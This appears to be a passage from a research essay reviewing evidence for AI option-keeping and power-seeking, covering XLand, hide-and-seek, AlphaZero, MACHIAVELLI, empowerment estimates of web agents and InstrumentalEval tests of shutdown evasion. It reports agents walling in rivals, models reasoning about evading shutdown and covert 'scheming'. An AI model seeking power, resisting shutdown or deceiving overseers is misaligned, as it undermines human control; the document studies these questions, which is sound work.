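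A change to the two-door world shows how weak the lesson from such training can be. Suppose that in training the side room has a door back to the start, and the goal is exit 3. An agent that goes left by mistake can return and go right, arriving two steps late. At γ = 0.99, it loses about 2 per cent of its discounted reward. If someone then locks the door back for the test, an agent that makes the same mistake loses all of its reward, even though training only slightly discouraged going left.

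The failure is strong evidence that training on many varied tasks in XLand did not give the agents a general caution about irreversible steps, since they should have shown such caution at the edge of a chasm. It doesn't show that agents can't learn to avoid traps, because these agents never had the chance to learn. It also doesn't refute the power-seeking theorems, which concern optimal policies.

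### Changing the goal halfway through

XLand agents normally had one goal per episode. To test whether they could adapt to a new goal partway through, Stooke and colleagues chose 500 test tasks whose goals each had a single condition. They made each episode one and a half times its usual length and changed the agent's goal after the first third. The other players did nothing. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent whose memory was erased at the switch.

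The result shows that an agent pursuing one goal can switch to another, but not that it had prepared for the change. The agents had never experienced a change of goal in training, so they had no reason to expect one. The worlds also came from the ordinary test set, where there was no danger of falling into a trap, so even an agent that gave no thought to the future would usually have been able to pursue the second goal.

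The comparison also couldn't have revealed many losses of options because, as Stooke and colleagues describe it, they reset only the agent's memory, not the world. If the agent had thrown a necessary object out of reach while pursuing the first goal, the object would have stayed out of reach with or without the memory reset, and both scores would have fallen.

A better test would include an irreversible choice before the goal changes. In the two-door world, the first goal should be equally easy to achieve through either door, but only the right-hand door should leave the second goal possible. Changing the goal from exit 3 to exit 2 once the agent was in the hall would not be enough. Exit 3 is on the right, so the agent would have a reason to go right even if it were not keeping options open. If training had included such changes, task reward alone would favour preparing for them, as it does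 for an agent that learns its goal late.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's next XLand agent did encounter dead ends in training. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, added rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent often couldn't see the rules and had to discover them. Some rules were dead ends that could use up an object the goal needed and make the task unsolvable. Bauer and colleagues included these to discourage the agent from triggering every rule it could.

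If this agent had learned to protect its materials, the task reward would therefore be enough to explain it. But mistakes during training also did little lasting harm, because each task consisted of one to six *trials*, and the world returned to its initial state after each one while the agent kept its memory. This agent also received its previous reward as an input, so it could learn from its mistakes more directly than the 2021 agent.

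Suppose that one of two combinations of objects produces the goal object and the other destroys the ingredients. An agent that doesn't know which is which can try one at random. If it remembers the result, it can succeed in every later trial, so over k trials its average success rate is

$$\frac{k-\tfrac12}{k}$$

This is 50 per cent for one trial and about 92 per cent for six. Refusing to risk a dead end would earn nothing. With resets, the best policy can therefore be to walk into dead ends early on, so this behaviour isn't evidence that the agent is indifferent to losing options.

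Bauer and colleagues observed a similar pattern in a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears. With only one or two trials, the agent tried different combinations and reached either the solution or a dead end. With more trials, it reached the solution more reliably and quickly. It also improved with extra trials on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 unseen tasks. These scores come from the last trial of each task, so they measure how well the agent had learned, not how many times it hit a dead end in earlier trials.

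In another test task, Two Doors, the goal object is behind one of two doors at opposite ends of the world, and the agent has time to reach only one per trial. The task resembles the running example only in name, because neither door offers more options than the other and a wrong choice wastes only the rest of that trial. To test option-keeping, the experimenters would have to remove the resets or make one door lead to more possibilities.

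### Learning when nothing resets

The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) varies reversibility directly, although its agents each learn a single task. It compares agents whose world resets after each episode with agents that have to keep going in the same world. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm moves objects on a table, and anything that falls off is lost. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10 to 95 per cent for agents trained without resets, but stayed at zero for those trained with resets.

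An agent with resets can fall into a trap, miss the rest of that episode's reward and learn from the experience. An agent without resets has more to lose, but the first trap ends its learning. If the risk of being trapped never drops below 0.1 per cent per step, its chance of still being free after 5,000 steps is below 1 per cent. The XLand agents had resets but encountered no traps, so they couldn't learn to avoid them either.

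Shaik and Venkataraman also built a version of the table with a shelf that catches falling objects within the arm's reach. No run in that version ended in an irrecoverable state, because the shelf makes every fall recoverable. But objects left the table equally often in both versions, so the agents apparently did not become more careful when a fall was permanent.

Some agents can learn to avoid the trap even without resets. An agent trained with MoReFree, a method that plans with a learned model of the world, had to cross a region where an inward force holds anything moving too slowly. It got caught while exploring, but its final policy crossed at high speed and never got stuck in tests. The agent learned to get past one trap in one task, which doesn't show that it would protect its options elsewhere.

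### Dead ends that nobody announces

Today's general-purpose models have trained on a far wider range of tasks than the XLand agents. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on puzzle games played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In two of the six games, a legal move can make a level unsolvable. The agent can restart, but it has to notice the problem itself. A human player completed every set of levels, and the strongest model, GPT-6-Astra, completed all but the hard set of Bolt Unscrew.

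Lost options are easy to count in Bolt Unscrew. The player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes, and loses the level if the holes run out before another board comes loose. In three quarters of the moves agents made with only one hole free, they filled it and lost the level. In 28 of these 55 losing moves, the agent's explanation included a prediction that the move would release a board, which suggests that it didn't knowingly give up the last hole.

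In one hard level, a GPT-5.6 agent and a known solution both removed four boards in three moves and kept two holes free. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled both holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 attempts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents judge moves by the progress they can see rather than by the options the moves leave.

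The human player also reached dead ends, in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents. These figures don't fairly compare caution, because the human played all the hard levels and most agents never got that far. The players' later attempts are more revealing. On the fourth hard level, the human got stuck, changed the opening moves and succeeded on the third attempt. GPT-6-Astra, in a version of the test that let it write code, reached the same dead end in each of its first five attempts and succeeded on the eighth. However, this comparison covers only one human and one episode, and in the other game with dead ends GPT-6-Astra needed far fewer moves than the human.

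Zhang and colleagues then studied why GPT-5.6 models failed. One of these models recovered from only 8 of 24 lost positions, and it usually blamed its clicks for the rejected moves. When told in one sentence that the board needed recovery, it recovered from 23. But restarting did not lead to a better plan. None of 126 retries completed the level, whether or not the agent had a record of the failed attempt.

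Explaining the rules improved play only a little. When given a card that described each game, the model correctly stated 88 per cent of the rules, up from 43, but completed only 60 per cent of the levels, up from 50. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in a language agent playing Othello on a small board. The agent recognised that it should consider the consequences of its moves, but failed to compare the available moves on that basis.

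These agents had a reason to preserve the last hole, because of how the puzzle worked, but they often did not recognize that reason. The XLand agent at the chasm also had a reason to stay out, but it had no chance to learn it during training.

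## Checking the evidence from game-playing and language-model agents

An opponent reacts to the player, unlike a chasm or a puzzle board, and often the best way to beat an opponent is to take its options away. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents under this kind of pressure by having them play hide-and-seek against one another in a simulated physical world.

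### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Players can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders get a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and -1 otherwise, while the seekers get the opposite. A player that strays too far from the play area gets a reward of -10. For the first 40 per cent of each game the seekers can't move and nobody gets any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare.

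This reward has no term for using objects or keeping options open. The training method does include an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, but the bonus doesn't enter the estimates of future reward, so it gives the agents no reason to prefer places with more choices. As both teams improved, they nevertheless went from plain running and chasing to using tools:

| Games played so far | New strategy | Effect on options |
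|---|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together into a fort | Seekers can't get in; hiders confine themselves |
| 100 million | Seekers climb in over a ramp | Seekers regain access |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away first | Seekers lose the use of the ramps |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the fort | Seekers regain access |
| Later | Hiders lock every box and ramp before building | Seekers lose the use of the boxes too |

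The last two strategies surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the progression to end with the ramp defence. Box riding works because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box under its feet. The progression also depended on variety in the training worlds. With one player per team and no walls, it stopped after two stages.

A fort is an odd example of option-keeping because hiders inside it can move only a few steps, which reduces their short-horizon empowerment over their own position. Over a longer horizon they lose much less, because they can unlock the boxes and walk out. The seekers can't unlock anything the hiders have locked, so they lose options for the rest of the game. The hiders' task reward is enough to explain why they build forts, since being seen immediately lowers their reward.

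The agents that Ji and colleagues trained on empowerment in Crafter also built shelters, so the finished walls alone don't show which reward produced them. Removing the enemies from both games would help distinguish the two rewards. The empowerment agent would still have a reason to go wherever it could do more, whereas a hider would earn a reward of 1 per step wherever it stood.

Baker and colleagues found a more drastic case of taking options away when they changed the game so that seekers earned reward by eating food pellets and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobilized seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Trapping seekers directly protects the hiders' reward in this game because a trapped seeker can't eat, though out of context it looks like a drive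 to disempower rivals.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't cover these games as played. The theorems apply to MDPs, which have fixed transition probabilities, but each team's opponents keep learning, so the same action has different consequences at different stages of training. Freezing one team's policy would remove that particular obstacle. A researcher could then retrain the other team on many different rewards and count how often it locked up the ramps.

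### The same world with novelty rewards

To see whether curiosity would also lead to tool use, Baker and colleagues trained other agents in the hide-and-seek world without the game's reward. One group received a count-based reward of 0.1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had already visited a state. Another received the random-network novelty reward that Burda and colleagues used in Montezuma's Revenge.

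The count-based agents moved around and shifted boxes most when the count included only the boxes' positions on the floor. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the agents moved much less, and box movement fell particularly sharply. With so many details, almost any small change counts as a new state. The random-network agents did slightly better than the count-based ones when both used full observations. Unlike the hide-and-seek agents, the count-based agents therefore depended on a designer to choose which variables mattered, as empowerment agents do.

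This comparison measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is weak evidence about option-keeping. An agent could accidentally wall itself in while constantly moving boxes, or keep every route available while standing beside an open door.

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks. They compared agents pretrained on hide-and-seek with agents pretrained on the count-based reward and agents with no pretraining. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and finished with higher rewards on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the count-based agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind each wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than the agents with no pretraining, and reached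 the same final reward, although they had built shelters for millions of games.

The differences were small, and most of the results come from three training runs. On the lock-and-return task, agents from the last stage of hide-and-seek did 20 per cent better than agents from the first. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which came before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse easily.

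If the hiders had learned a general habit of securing their surroundings, these tests could easily have missed it, because none of them includes an opponent or mistakes that can't be undone, and two reward locking directly. A simpler test would put trained hiders in a world without seekers and count how often they still locked the ramps away. Locking ramps in that world would resemble the useless key-collecting that Langosco and colleagues found.

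### Mobility in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also learned by playing against itself, and its only reward was the result of each game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied how v changed over a million training steps.

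They scored positions on six concepts taken from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. One of the six was *mobility*, which measures how freely a player's pieces can move compared with the opponent's. The others were material (roughly, the value of the pieces on the board), imbalance, king safety, threats and space. They then looked for the weights w that best reproduced the network's estimate at each stage of training:

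$$\hat v=\tanh\Big(\sum_j w_j c_j+b\Big)$$

Here c is a concept's score in units of its standard deviation, and b is a constant. If mobility had a weight of 0.2 and b were zero, a position one standard deviation ahead in mobility and level on every other concept would have an estimated value of about 0.20. McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on another 30,000.

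Material became a useful predictor first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by mobility, king safety and threats from about 32,000 steps. Space came late, and its weight stayed comparatively low. McGrath and colleagues plot the weights as curves and mainly discuss the order in which they rise. They describe mobility as an important predictor that emerges relatively late, and think it plausible that a learner must understand what pieces are worth before it can benefit from moving them freely.

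A positive weight doesn't show that the network calculates mobility, because the network might use something that usually accompanies mobility, such as well-developed pieces. McGrath and colleagues say that their methods measure correlation, not causation. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions without having seen these results. His main themes were material and king safety, which agrees with some of the statistical results but gives no separate support for mobility.

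Mobility is closely related to empowerment over a very short horizon. If each legal move produces a different position, empowerment immediately after the move is the logarithm of the number of legal moves, so mobility and empowerment rank positions in the same order. Stockfish's score differs because it is relative to the opponent. Mobility and empowerment differ more over longer horizons, because empowerment then depends on how the opponent replies.

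During training, AlphaZero came to value positions where its pieces could move freely, but it also narrowed down the moves it would actually play. White has 20 possible first moves, so its empowerment just after moving is 4.32 bits throughout training. At first, the network gave all 20 moves roughly equal probability, and the entropy of its choice was also 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs.

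Mobility helps even when the only goal is to win, because a player doesn't know what the opponent will do next. As a rough illustration, if each available move had an independent 10 per cent chance of answering a new threat, a player with ten moves would have a 65 per cent chance of finding an answer, and a player with thirty would have a 96 per cent chance. The threat plays the same role as a goal that an agent learns only after choosing a room. Restricting the opponent is also part of winning, since checkmate requires attacking the king and leaving the opponent no legal move.

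None of this requires averaging over goals. Suppose we trained a value estimate in the two-door world with a reward only at exit 3, then fitted a weight for the number of exits in each room. The weight would be positive, because exit 3 is in the hall, which has more exits. If we moved the reward to exit 1, the weight would be negative. AlphaZero's positive weight for mobility is therefore good evidence that mobility helps to win at chess, but not that most goals favour it.

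### Power in text adventures

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) measures power in situations closer to human life. It contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Labels record each scene's points and any harm, deception or use of power. According to *AI Deception* (2023), which summarises the original findings, agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical restrictions achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often, and GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between success and ethical behaviour.

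Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, set out the scoring method. For k playthroughs, the power of a policy π is

$$\text{Power}(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(E_{\text{watts}}+E_{\text{money}}+E_{\text{well-being}}+E_{\text{influence}}\big)$$

Each E adds up one kind of power over all scenes in a playthrough. Watts stand for physical energy, money for economic power, well-being for effects on how well people in the game fare, and influence for effects on social status.

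This score is very different from POWER or empowerment, which measure the futures still open to an agent. It adds up effects that people have labelled along the path the agent took. An agent could therefore score highly after spending its whole fortune on one irreversible scheme, and it might score nothing for keeping many alternatives available. The total can also grow just because a playthrough has more scenes.

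Mujtaba and colleagues ran several kinds of agent on ten of the benchmark's test games, chosen because they covered the most ethical categories:

| Agent | Game points | Power (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Language model (LLaMA 2 7B) | 12.8 | 101 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained on game reward with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |
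| Trained on game reward, then steered away from such actions during play | 15.6 | 96 |

The reward-trained agent scored well above random play on both measures. The language model hardly beat random play on points, so its low power score is weak evidence of what it would do if it could play well. It is also a small, old model, and its result shouldn't be used in place of GPT-4's, let alone a current model's.

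The last two rows of the table matter most for instrumental convergence. The penalty, which applied to power-seeking and other harms, removed about 90 per cent of the power the agent had gained beyond the level of random play, but only about 7 per cent of its points. Most of that power was therefore unnecessary for scoring well in these games. Steering an agent after ordinary training lowered its score by almost half, probably because it had learned routes that used power and had no chance to learn others. The routes an agent happens to find can therefore make power look more essential than it is.

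The games' rewards also make the evidence harder to interpret. If a game awards points for becoming rich or winning an election, the agent gains power as a goal in itself. To show that an agent gains power as a means to something else, a researcher would have to separate those points from the rest, or keep the same story and vary which endings earn points.

### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

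For an agent that works in text, even counting reachable states is difficult, because two sentences can describe the same state in different words. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which they revised in 2026, developed an estimator called EELMA for such cases. It estimates effective empowerment, the information that the agent's actual choices send to later states:

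$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s_t}\big[I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

The action a is a single step, and s\* is the state at a random later time. EELMA works from records of what the agent saw and did:

1. A language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same state get similar lists.
2. One network learns to pick out the true later observation from a set that also includes observations from other runs. It sees only the agent's present observation.
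3. Another network does the same task but also sees the agent's action.
4. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action helps to identify what comes later.

If an agent in the hall reliably takes whichever of the three exits it was asked for, knowing its action raises the probability of the true outcome from one third to 1, a gain of 1.58 bits. An agent whose goal is always exit 3 scores zero. Song and colleagues therefore recorded agents pursuing many different goals, although the estimator is not given the goals or rewards.

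In a small grid world and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the researchers could calculate the true empowerment values. The estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents with higher empowerment generally earned more reward. When the researchers stopped asking agents to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

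They then tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. Empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. The correlation across all the sites pooled together was only 0.39, but this was still higher than for simple measures of variety such as the number of states visited.

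Some agents had high empowerment scores without performing well. On the Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B had fairly high empowerment but did badly because it left the test for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. In a customer-service test with pass rates of 3 to 7 per cent, smaller models had higher empowerment scores because they invented many invalid commands and got many different error messages. Empowerment does correlate with success across agents, but only under some conditions, and the correlation is evidence about competence more than about any preference for keeping options open.

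Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gained a lot of control. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could work. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but this estimate can be.) The difference was clear for passwords alone but not statistically significant for usernames.

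Logging in brought no reward by itself but was required for every task, so it fits the everyday idea of an instrumental goal. But GPT-4o would have had to log in for any one of those tasks, even if it had no tendency to seek an administrator's other options. A more revealing experiment would leave the password where the agent could find it and assign a task that didn't require logging in. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they propose the measure as a way to pick out moments that deserve closer inspection.

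### Does reinforcement training increase instrumental goals?

In 2025, He and colleagues asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, is a set of prompts about evading shutdown and similar actions. Alparslan and colleagues later gave these prompts to OLMo-3 and found that its rate of instrumental reasoning rose and then fell during training.

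Much of the rise came before the reinforcement learning that Alparslan and colleagues set out to study, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of it. After learning to imitate example answers, and before starting on checkable tasks, the model was trained on preferred and rejected answers. By the end of that stage, the rate had already risen from 25.0 per cent to 38.2. During reinforcement learning, it was 34.2 per cent at step 175, 46.1 at step 200 and 38.2 at step 275. Each prompt accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the peak could be partly chance.

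The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the first and last of these versions, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental reasoning and only 3 started to. Two judge models agreed on 88 per cent of the final responses. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 per cent to 22.4, although Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the stages in between. This model, with 32 billion parameters, had a higher rate at both points than the 7-billion-parameter model.

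The limit on response length may have contributed. Alparslan and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words. If later versions reasoned at greater length, more of their answers might have been cut off before reaching a plan. Scoring complete answers would show whether this happened.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct mathematics or code gives it little direct reason to gather resources or preserve itself. One would expect this from the task alone, since a maths problem ends with its answer and there is usually nothing to gain from keeping options open afterwards. The experiment still counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning of any kind makes instrumental reasoning more common.

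### Imitating human text

Language models can learn option-keeping from human text, which the hide-and-seek agents and AlphaZero weren't trained on. People have often written about saving for emergencies, preserving relationships and getting into positions of influence. They have also written stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and essays explaining why a machine with almost any goal would resist. A model trained to continue such text can produce the behaviour the theory predicts without working out that this behaviour would help with its task.

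Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want. They argue that because the training data contain human strategies for gaining power and resources, it is reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise them. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't establish what the actor wants or would do off stage.

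A model could easily treat the prompts in InstrumentalEval as role-play. One asks the model to run a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and invites it to describe subtle measures that people might not notice at once. Another tells it that its boss may replace it and cares only about results. A good continuation of either story could easily include deception. Alparslan and colleagues checked three features of the framing, such as whether the prompt presented humans as an obstacle, and found that together they explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. Those features alone therefore probably didn't produce the trend. Imitation is still possible, since a neutrally worded prompt can resemble a familiar story.

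In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to let itself be shut down, then report how often it keeps working. Summerfield and colleagues recommend proper controls, such as testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, researchers could tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers equally often about desserts, its behaviour in the shutdown experiments may be confusion about conflicting instructions rather than resistance to shutdown.

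The two-door world suggests another control. An experimenter could describe the rooms in text and vary which room has more exits separately from which one sounds freer. In half the trials, the room with three exits would be called a "cramped cell" and the room with one exit an "open plaza". The model would learn its goal only after entering a room, so an agent that understood the layout would pick the room with three exits whatever its name. If the model chose by name instead, that would suggest it was imitating familiar language. Choosing by the number of exits would show that it had used the layout, although it might still have learned from human advice that more exits are better.

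Imitation can still be harmful, because a model that copies a plan to evade shutdown could carry it out if it had the necessary access. Human writing also records what has helped people reach their goals, so a model that imitates it may often keep options open at the right moments. But behaviour learned this way isn't independent evidence for the theory, because the writers had already noticed the pattern and may even have been explaining the theory.

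Comparing versions of the same model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The versions of OLMo-3 that Alparslan and colleagues tested were all initially trained on the same text, so differences in that text can't explain why the rate fell. Later training must have changed something, but that could be the model's goals or only its tendency to play the part of a scheming machine.

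## Judging whether an observation confirms the theory

The power-seeking theorems are conditional. If an environment has a certain symmetry, then most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to keep options open. Watching agents can't make this more or less certain, just as measuring a wooden triangle can't confirm Pythagoras's theorem. Measuring can tell a carpenter whether a corner is close enough to a right angle for the theorem to be useful. Observations of agents can do a similar job by testing three bridging assumptions:

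- The environment has the symmetry, so the larger side contains a copy of everything on the smaller side.
- Training does not favour the exceptional goals, the minority for which giving up options is best.
- The agent optimises well enough to act on its goal, or its training is at least retargetable, so that moving the reward moves the behaviour.

A researcher can check the symmetry by reading the environment's rules, but testing the other two assumptions requires experiments. If a prediction based on all three fails, at least one of them is false, though the failure alone doesn't show which. If the prediction succeeds, that supports them only to the extent that the behaviour would have been less likely without them.

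Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ and an observation E,

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If it is 1, the observation gives no reason to prefer either explanation, however striking the behaviour looks.

### Eight right turns

Suppose a researcher watches one agent for eight episodes in the two-door world, and it goes right every time. The table gives four possible explanations. In those where the agent has a goal, the goal is equally likely to be at any of the four exits in each episode.

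| Explanation | Chance of going right in one episode | Chance of eight right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in preference for options | 1 | 1 |
| Training in which the agent learns its goal inside the room | 1 | 1 |
| Training in which the agent learns its goal at the start | 3/4 | 0.10 |
| Indifference between the doors | 1/2 | 0.004 |

The eight right turns are strong evidence against indifference. They are 256 times as likely under either of the top two explanations as under indifference, and about 10 times as likely as under the third explanation, an agent that learns its goal at the start. A researcher who initially thought all four equally likely should now give 47.5 per cent to each of the top two, 4.8 per cent to the third and 0.2 per cent to indifference. Even eighty more right turns would not distinguish a built-in preference from late-goal training. A permanent reward at exit 3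 would also make eight right turns certain, and so would a habit of turning right.

None of these quite matches the theorems, where each agent has one reward function from the start. Matching them would require picking one exit at random, putting the reward there permanently and training an agent until it behaved optimally. The chance of seeing eight right turns would then be 3/4 instead of 0.10, because the first turn determines the other seven. Watching one agent for longer would still give only one sample from the population that the theorem covers.

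Such a draw is weak evidence. Suppose we want to know whether people spread their goals evenly over the four exits or evenly over the two doors. The probability that an agent goes right is 3/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, so seeing one go right favours the first by only 1.5 to 1. Many reports of emergent option-keeping have the same weakness, because the thousands of games they describe were all played by agents with the same reward.

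### Telling the agent its goal

The researcher can distinguish a built-in preference from late-goal training by telling the agent at the start that its goal is exit 1. An agent rewarded only for empowerment still goes right, because the announcement doesn't change the number of exits. An agent trained to reach its goal should go left, since it no longer needs the hall's other exits. If each agent makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time, a single left turn favours late-goal training by 19 to 1.

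An agent that has only ever received its goal inside a room may not have learned to use a goal announced at the start, and could go right from habit. The researcher should therefore announce the goal at the start in some training episodes, perhaps one in five. The task would still favour going right in the other episodes.

A left turn doesn't rule out a weak built-in preference for empowerment alongside the task reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the requested exit, plus w for each bit of empowerment in the room it enters. If it is told to go to exit 1, it earns 1 by going left and 1.58w by going right, so it goes left whenever w is below about 0.63.

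To detect a smaller w, the researcher can offer the agent a choice between a prize of 1 at exit 1 and a smaller prize at exit 3, then raise the smaller prize until the agent switches. An agent that maximizes only the prize switches when the two prizes are equal. An agent that switches at 0.84 gives up 0.16 for 1.58 bits, so its w is about 0.1 (0.16 / 1.58).

### Testing a population of agents

The theorem is a count over reward functions, so a direct test has to vary the reward. In the two-door world, a researcher could put a reward of 1 at one exit and 0 elsewhere, then train 20 agents separately for each of the four placements. If all 80 agents learn their task, 60 will go right, which is the predicted 3/4.

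The total can mislead, so the researcher should also report how many agents went right for each placement. The table shows the expected results in five cases, using averages where chance is involved.

| What the agents do | Reward at exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Total going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the reward | 0 of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 of 80 |
| Choose an exit at random and go there | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
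| Toss a coin between the doors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Go to the reward, but never discover exits 3 and 4 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Prefer the room with more exits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Agents that choose a random destination match the predicted total without learning anything about their rewards. They can be identified from the breakdown, because 15 of them go right even when the reward is on the left. In the fourth row, agents whose reward is at an undiscovered exit never receive it and choose a door at random.

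A shortfall would show that this training method, in this environment, doesn't produce agents close enough to optimal for the prediction to apply to them. If a fraction p of the agents learn their task and the rest choose left or right with equal odds, an average of 40 + 20p will go right. A total of 52 would suggest that about 60 per cent had learned. If longer training or better exploration closed the gap, that would fit Turner and Tadepalli's expectation that better methods are more retargetable. If more than 60 went right, the researcher should look for something that directly rewards keeping options open, such as an entropy bonus.

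Varying the number of exits makes the test harder to pass by accident. With one exit on the left and k on the right, the predicted share is k/(k+1), or 75 per cent for three exits, 91 for ten and 97 for thirty. Real learners may fall short of these predictions as k grows, because they have more exits to discover. Turner and colleagues similarly ask whether an environment with a million suitable swaps creates stronger incentives than one with only a single swap.

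In an environment this small, success mainly shows that the learning algorithm works. The test would be more informative in an environment where a researcher can identify the swap but can't be sure that agents will find the options on the larger side.

Even a perfect result wouldn't show whether real goals favour the exceptions, because the experimenter chose to use all four placements equally often. Testing that requires rewards chosen by people who have their own purposes and don't know about the theory. Suppose 20 such people each choose an exit, and 15 of the resulting agents go right. That result would favour the hypothesis that goals are spread evenly over exits, rather than over doors, by about 14 to 1. If 12 of the 20 had chosen exit 1 instead, most of the agents would have gone left, but the theorem would still be true.

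### Further tests

A few changes to the two-door world can distinguish explanations that look alike at first. The table compares four agents: one with an empowerment reward, one trained to reach a goal it learns inside the room, one with a small entropy bonus and the same reward at every exit, and one with a fixed habit of turning right.

| Test | Empowerment reward | Task reward, late goal | Entropy bonus, equal exits | Habit of turning right |
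|---|---|---|---|---|
| The way to the right-hand door has a pit and a safe detour; training had no pits | Takes the detour if it recalculates empowerment there | May fall in | May fall in | Falls in |
| Retrain without any entropy bonus | Still goes right | Still goes right | No preference | Still goes right, unless the bonus created the habit |
| The side room gains five exits that never carry a reward | Goes left | Goes right | Usually goes right | Goes right |
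| The right-hand door ends the episode 80% of the time | Goes right | Goes left | Usually goes left | Goes right |
| The agent may wait in the hall, then gets a request for exit 3 | Stays in the hall | Takes exit 3 | Takes exit 3 if the request comes with a large enough reward | Not determined |

With its five useless exits, the side room has six exits and 2.58 bits of empowerment, compared with three exits and 1.58 bits for the hall. No task uses those five exits, so training on the tasks gives an agent no reason to seek them. An agent that goes left into the side room therefore either seeks options for their own sake or has learned to value every exit.

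The dangerous door tests how much risk an agent will accept for more options. An agent that learns its goal late succeeds 75 per cent of the time from the hall on the right and 25 per cent from the side room on the left. If the right door carries an 80 per cent risk of death, the agent's chance of success there falls to 15 per cent, so it should go left. It should go right only if the risk is below two thirds. At the same 80 per cent risk, the empowerment agent compares an average of 0.32 bits on the right with zero on the left, and it should go right at any risk short of certain death. Both agents need training episodes with risky doors to learn about the danger.

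The pit is the hardest test to interpret. A program that calculates empowerment from an accurate model of the new layout will assign the pit zero empowerment. A network trained on empowerment in layouts without pits may walk into one as readily as an agent trained on tasks. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence of which reward an agent had. Passing it would be more informative, particularly if the agent also avoided traps that looked quite different, such as one-way doors or glue.

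### The chasm and the strongest positive cases

DeepMind's XLand agent fell into a chasm and couldn't get out, in a situation like the pit test. The fall is evidence against the agent having a general caution about irreversible steps.

The bridging assumption that failed was the one about optimisation, because the agent didn't optimise its goal outside the conditions of training. The goal itself doesn't seem to have been exceptional, since the experimenters stated it and it called for staying out of the chasm. It would be wrong to conclude from this failure that the agent didn't value its options.

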